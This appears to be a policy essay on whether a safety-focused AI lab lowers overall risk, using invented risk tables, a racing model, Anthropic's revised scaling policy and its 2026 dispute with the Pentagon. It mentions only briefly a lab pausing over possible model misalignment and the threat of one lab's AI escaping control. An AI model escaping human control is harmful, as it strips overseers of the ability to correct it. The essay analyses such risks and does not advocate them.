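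OpenAI paused some model development in August while it worked through possible misalignment. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares that month to a motor race under a caution flag, when everyone slows and nobody overtakes. The companies had no formal agreement to slow down. But the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with others leading the frontier, and Google had slipped back, so few companies were in a position to take advantage of the pause. Siegler also mentions less flattering explanations, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to cut spending before going public.

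On 30 November OpenAI published two safety principles for the whole industry within hours of Amodei's essay. It had issued its own framework for managing frontier models twelve days earlier, so the principles were at most partly a response to Anthropic. OpenAI's August pause also had its own causes. Labs that slow down at about the same time because they ran into similar problems look the same as labs that match each other, but only matching would show us what to expect if one lab stopped.

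There is little sign yet of anyone speeding up to fill a gap, but there hasn't been much of a gap. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was measuring Anthropic's doubled pace in the same weeks that Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A company working at that pace could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 21 months. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway.

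Companies that are behind are the most likely to use the time. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would entrench the leading labs just as others are trying to catch up. That would happen if the rules applied to everyone. If only the leaders held back, the others could catch up, and the leaders' restraint would gain less time the longer it lasted.

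Anthropic's delay, which runs from November into January, could become a small test of replacement. An outsider would want to know when OpenAI and Google start their next pretraining runs, whether they changed those dates after 30 November, and how strong the resulting models are. Labs rarely publish the dates. Model strength might become easier to compare. InfoQ reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the whole industry compare models by perplexity, a measure of next-word prediction. Every lab would have to use the same test text.

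## Measuring replacement by who leads

Frontier AI could reach a dangerous level on the same day whether or not Lab S exists, but with a different lab in the lead. The leader-identity effect is how a lab's existence changes who is likely to lead, and on what terms.

To put a number on it, we guess the chance that each lab leads when leading matters and the chance that it causes a disaster if it leads. "When leading matters" might mean the year in which AI takes over most AI research, or the year in which a model could first help someone build a dangerous virus. We multiply the two guesses for each lab and add up the results, once with S and once without. All the figures here are invented.

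| Lab | Risk if it leads | Chance of leading, with S | Chance of leading, without S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (safety-focused) | 5% | 45% | – |
| A (rival) | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| B (rival) | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Total risk | | 9.25% | 13% |

With S, the three products are 2.25, 4 and 3 percent, which add up to 9.25 percent. Without S, the two products are 7 and 6 percent, which add up to 13 percent. S therefore lowers the risk by 3.75 percentage points.

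A shorter calculation gives the same answer. Without S, its 45 percent chance of leading passes to A (30 points) and B (15 points), whose average risk, weighted by those shares, is 13.3 percent. The effect is 45 percent of the difference between that and S's 5 percent. So S reduces risk only if it has a real chance of leading and the labs that would lead in its place are riskier. If they would be just as careful, replacement is complete by this measure, even if S's absence delays the frontier by years. Oil economists correct for dirtier barrels in much the same way, except that here only the leading lab counts.

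The calculation assumes that A and B behave the same whether or not S exists. But a third strong lab might make every lab hurry, including S. If S's presence raises every lab's risk by a fifth, the total with S is 11.1 percent and about half the gain disappears. If it raises every lab's risk by more than about 41 percent (13 divided by 9.25), the whole gain disappears. S's own risk would then be about 7 percent, still lower than the 10 percent A would pose without S, so S could be the most careful lab in the world without making the world safer.

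### Why an extra lab might make the others careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how this hurry could arise. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

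A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The model's solution is the set of precaution levels at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

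s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With more teams, each one wins less often and so has less to lose by being reckless, while the reward for cutting corners stays the same.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's caution depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. If the leader's precautions are 0.6, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own to 0.3, which gives it a 30 percent chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 to the runner-up, which is also 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more cautious, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. With a lead of 0.1, the leader can take precautions of only 0.2 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent.

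In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take bigger risks. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% |

Adding a third team raises the risk by half if teams know only their own capability, and by slightly more than a quarter if they know everyone's. Lab S's break-even figure of 41 percent lies between the two. Other settings give different results, so the model can't establish whether S does more good than harm, but it does show that a hurry effect large enough to cancel S's advantage is plausible.

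The version in which everyone's capability is known also applies to the three labs. S, at level 24, is two levels ahead of A, at 22. Without S, A would be four levels ahead of B, at 18, if neither had learned anything from S. By the model's logic, A could then be twice as cautious as S can be now, which might make up for A's worse character.

Adding a third team can lower the risk. If enmity is 0.5, μ is 4 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7 to 3.1 percent, because only weak teams gamble in that version and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With μ at 2 and all capabilities known, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent for two teams and from 53 to 32 percent for three. Three teams with the lower enmity are therefore safer than two with the higher. NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a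 supply chain risk* (2026) traces a "bitter rivalry" between Anthropic and OpenAI to the departure of the OpenAI leaders who founded Anthropic, so the founding may have increased enmity in the race as well as adding a team.

The model also implies that the risk is lowest when nobody knows anybody's capability. Public benchmarks make labs' positions much easier to compare, and a shared measure of next-word prediction, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026, would make this even easier. But labs can hardly agree to slow down together if they can't tell who is ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

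Taken literally, the model is too pessimistic. It predicts that two teams who know they are tied will take no precautions, yet Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks when it was level with OpenAI. Real labs have customers, regulators and employees who punish recklessness, and some precautions, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, also make it sell better. The model also gives every team the same character, so it can explain why S might make A less careful, but it leaves out the reason for wanting S to win.

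### Anthropic's case, and a promise it dropped

Anthropic explained in its 2023 core views that it builds AI models because many safety problems show up only in the strongest ones, so somebody who takes those problems seriously has to have such models. This is a reason to be near the front, though not necessarily to lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has come closer to giving a reason to lead.

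According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Semafor reports that version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this pledge with more flexible responses.

The company's reason is that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would lead the way. This is the leader-identity argument, in which S's chance of leading passes to higher-risk labs if S pauses alone. The company adds, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that the developer who paused could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

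Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for regular risk reports (some with outside reviewers), a public roadmap for safety work, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Critics reply that competition changes a lab's character. In the example, S's risk of 5 percent might describe the lab its founders intended. If years of racing raise S's risk to 10 percent, the same as A's, the total with S is 11.5 percent instead of 9.25 percent. If S's presence also makes A and B hurry, raising their risks by a fifth, the total is 12.9 percent and the gain from having S almost disappears.

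The dropped pledge is their strongest evidence, because a promise to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing. They also have a long critical post on a forum for effective altruists, a movement from which Anthropic has drawn staff and early investors. The post reports that two of those investors left conversations with Amodei believing that the company would not push the frontier. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push it. Some employees answered that not pushing the frontier had been the company's strategy at the time, never an explicit commitment. The post also quotes a message in which Amodei, discussing money from Gulf states, conceded that the hope of future investment gives investors some soft power over a company. He proposed taking money that came without conditions and holding firm if investors asked for more.

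Anthropic's defenders can argue that changing a rule doesn't mean abandoning its purpose. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that when safety requirements are set out in a fixed list, those that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks never make the list. That is a fair criticism of fixed lists, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop its pledge to pause, since a company can revise its tests and still promise to stop if it fails them.

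Semafor also quotes a board member who described the old approach as tying the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Ulysses had himself tied up because he expected to change his mind when he heard the sirens, so the comparison supports the critics more than the company.

Both sides agree that a lone lab can't do much. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators. So a fair test of S's character is whether it keeps its promises when doing so is expensive but still achieves something. Anthropic faced a test closer to this three days after it dropped the pause pledge.

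### The Pentagon changes supplier

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A few months later the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that act without human control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

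Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported in February that the Pentagon was pushing four leading labs, including Anthropic, to accept the same terms. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day the new scaling policy took effect. He praised Claude's abilities and said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

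The threat to cut Anthropic off makes sense if other vendors can do its work, but the threat to compel it makes sense only if they can't. Amodei (2026) called the two threats "inherently contradictory" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He refused, and offered to help move the work to another provider if the department wanted one.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems hours later. Altman later admitted he shouldn't have rushed the deal because it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

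The contract moved within hours, but the work took a little over seven months. On 17 March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported the department's AI chief as saying that it would need more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. By 10 September, about 90 percent of classified work had moved, according to Emil Michael, the official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, quoted in Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools, including for analysis of intelligence data in a system called Maven.

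Seven months is slow for software but quick for replacing a supplier so deeply embedded in military systems, and Anthropic had offered to help. Measured by output, replacement looks nearly complete. Michael says that Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and find xAI's Grok much faster than either. He was a party to the dispute, so he isn't a neutral judge of the new suppliers. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was worth four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to limits of the government's platform, such as its lack of AI agents, rather than to the models on it.

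According to the court order, officials also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the ban, and by August they were discussing the use of its new Mythos model in several sensitive areas. The department could replace Claude for everyday intelligence work, but it was still interested in Mythos, which other labs hadn't matched.

#### Different suppliers, different terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses and an amendment of 2 March, so readers can see what else changed when the supplier did.

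| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Two uses forbidden, most others allowed | All lawful purposes, within stated limits |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | No deliberate surveillance, including with data bought from brokers |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | Can't direct them independently where law or department policy requires human control |
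| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, OpenAI's own filters, cloud-only use, cleared staff |

OpenAI argues that its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's, and its argument has some merit on enforcement. The court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual and that the company could not directly see how the department used its model. OpenAI runs its own filters and keeps its models off the field devices that an autonomous weapon would depend on.

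On weapons, though, OpenAI's wording is weaker. Its limit applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules as they stand today. The published clauses give a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons, but the sentence about human control includes no date. If the department relaxed its policy, the cloud-only arrangement would be a better safeguard than that sentence.

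The two companies ended up with similar positions on surveillance. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei warned that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing. OpenAI's original clauses didn't mention bought data, but the amendment does. It also keeps the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, from using the service without a new agreement. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes the messy public quarrel during which this happened. OpenAI may have added the wording because of Anthropic's stand, because of its own staff, or because people were uninstalling ChatGPT that week, but it is hard to believe that the clause would exist if Anthropic had quietly signed.

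So the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's service but not all of its terms, and Anthropic's refusal probably improved the terms OpenAI agreed to. But *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's unclassified platform now offers models from three companies. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake because the leading model changes every month, or even every week. With several suppliers, the department can give a job to whichever has the loosest terms, so OpenAI's limits protect people only from what OpenAI's models do.

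For the leader-identity effect, the episode suggests that S can keep its principles under competition but that its power is limited. Anthropic gave up a large customer and risked much larger losses, since the order also barred defence contractors from doing business with it. But although Anthropic had been the first frontier company on the government's classified networks, its lead there lasted only as long as the government accepted its conditions.

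A government can also override a leader's terms without replacing the leader, as the threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. If S led and there were an even chance that a government would force it to behave like A, the risk under S would be 7.5 percent, the total risk with S would be 10.4 percent, and the gain would fall from 3.75 points to about 2.6.

The courts have split on whether the government went too far. In August, the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that in September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, 2–1, on a label imposed under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United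 States Department of War*. If the September ruling stands, other labs will know that they can lose more than the contract by refusing a government's terms.

### Influence on labs that stay ahead

The table of chances leaves out S's influence on its rivals, which can make them safer even if S never leads. The Pentagon amendment is an example of this. Suppose S has no chance of leading, A has a 70 percent chance and B has a 30 percent chance, and the total risk is 13 percent. If S's example prompts both rivals to cut their risk by 29 percent, the total falls to about 9.25 percent, the same as when S had a 45 percent chance of leading and influenced nobody.

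A lab can influence its rivals through their employees. Fortune (2026) reports that the day before the Pentagon's deadline, more than 100 Google workers asked their company's chief scientist for limits on military use like Anthropic's. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Neither company had to change anything as a result, but labs compete hard for researchers and can't ignore their wishes for long.

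Standards can spread in the same way. OpenAI published its own framework for dangerous capabilities in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first scaling policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI writes that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The question of redundancy applies to Anthropic's credit here too, because the British government was asking the leading labs for safety policies in the autumn of 2023, and OpenAI might well have written one without Anthropic's example.

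Laws matter more, because they bind every lab, including those that care least. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois, all mainly about disclosure, and that its peers have come to agree with positions it has held for years. In the same essay, he proposes that qualified outsiders test the strongest models for four kinds of danger, and that the government be able to block a release. If such a rule took effect and halved the risk from every lab, it would reduce risk more than S's whole chance of leading does in the example.

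People disagree, however, about whether this influence is good or bad. The critical forum post accuses Anthropic of working to weaken RAISE and SB 1047, a tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Amodei admits to mixed feelings about SB 1047, which he feared would enforce precautions against the wrong dangers. If the critics are right, Anthropic's reputation for caution made its objections more damaging than the same objections from another company. Other labs can also follow a careful lab when it retreats. Any lab that wants to drop its promise to pause can now cite Anthropic's reasons for dropping its own.

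Influence also weakens the case for building frontier models, because organisations that build none have it too. METR, for example, got eleven weeks inside Anthropic without training one. Anthropic argues that companies listen more to a competitor that is ahead of them. OpenAI's amendment fits this argument, since a think tank's refusal to supply the Pentagon would have made no difference.

### Guessed risks and several kinds of leader

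Nobody has measured the risks in the example, and the result depends more on the differences between them than on their size. Suppose the labs were more alike, with risks of 5 percent for S, 5 for A and 6 for B. The total would be 5.15 percent with S and 5.3 percent without it. S would still help, but a hurry effect of 3 percent would be enough to cancel the benefit. OpenAI says that several frontier labs generally share its limits on military use. If the labs were also that similar on safety in general, the case for S would be weak.

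The people who make these guesses are also rarely neutral. Staff at S chose to work there, probably because they trust it, and they know its precautions better than A's. One way to check for bias is to ask A's staff to estimate the risk from each lab too, and see whether they also put S lowest.

"Leader" is just as hard to define. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had equally good public models, ChatGPT had by far the most users, and Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI. The lab with the most computing power might be neither of them. Which measure matters depends on the danger. Having the best internal model and the most chips probably matters most for an AI that improves itself, while having the most users probably matters most for manipulation of the public.

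S might have a 45 percent chance of having the best model but only a 10 percent chance of having the most users. If A's chance of having the most users is then 65 percent and B's is 25, and their chances without S are 70 and 30 as before, the total is 12 percent with S and 13 percent without. A hurry effect of about 8 percent would cancel that difference.

The comparison should also include what S's founders would have done otherwise. Without S, its people might have stayed at A and made it more careful. If that had lowered A's risk from 10 to 7 percent, the total risk without S would be 10.9 percent, and S's benefit would shrink to 1.65 percentage points. To eliminate that benefit, they would have had to lower A's risk to about 4.6 percent, below that of their own lab, which seems a lot to expect of a minority inside a company they left.

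The biggest assumption is that only the leader can cause a disaster. This fits the fear that one lab's AI escapes control or that one company gains decisive power, provided that the lead lasts long enough to matter. It fits bioterrorism badly, because a model in third place may be good enough to help a terrorist. If every lab could cause a disaster independently of the others, with the same risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 31.6 percent with S and 28 percent without it. S would then add 3.6 percentage points of risk despite being the most careful lab, unless its influence made the others safer.
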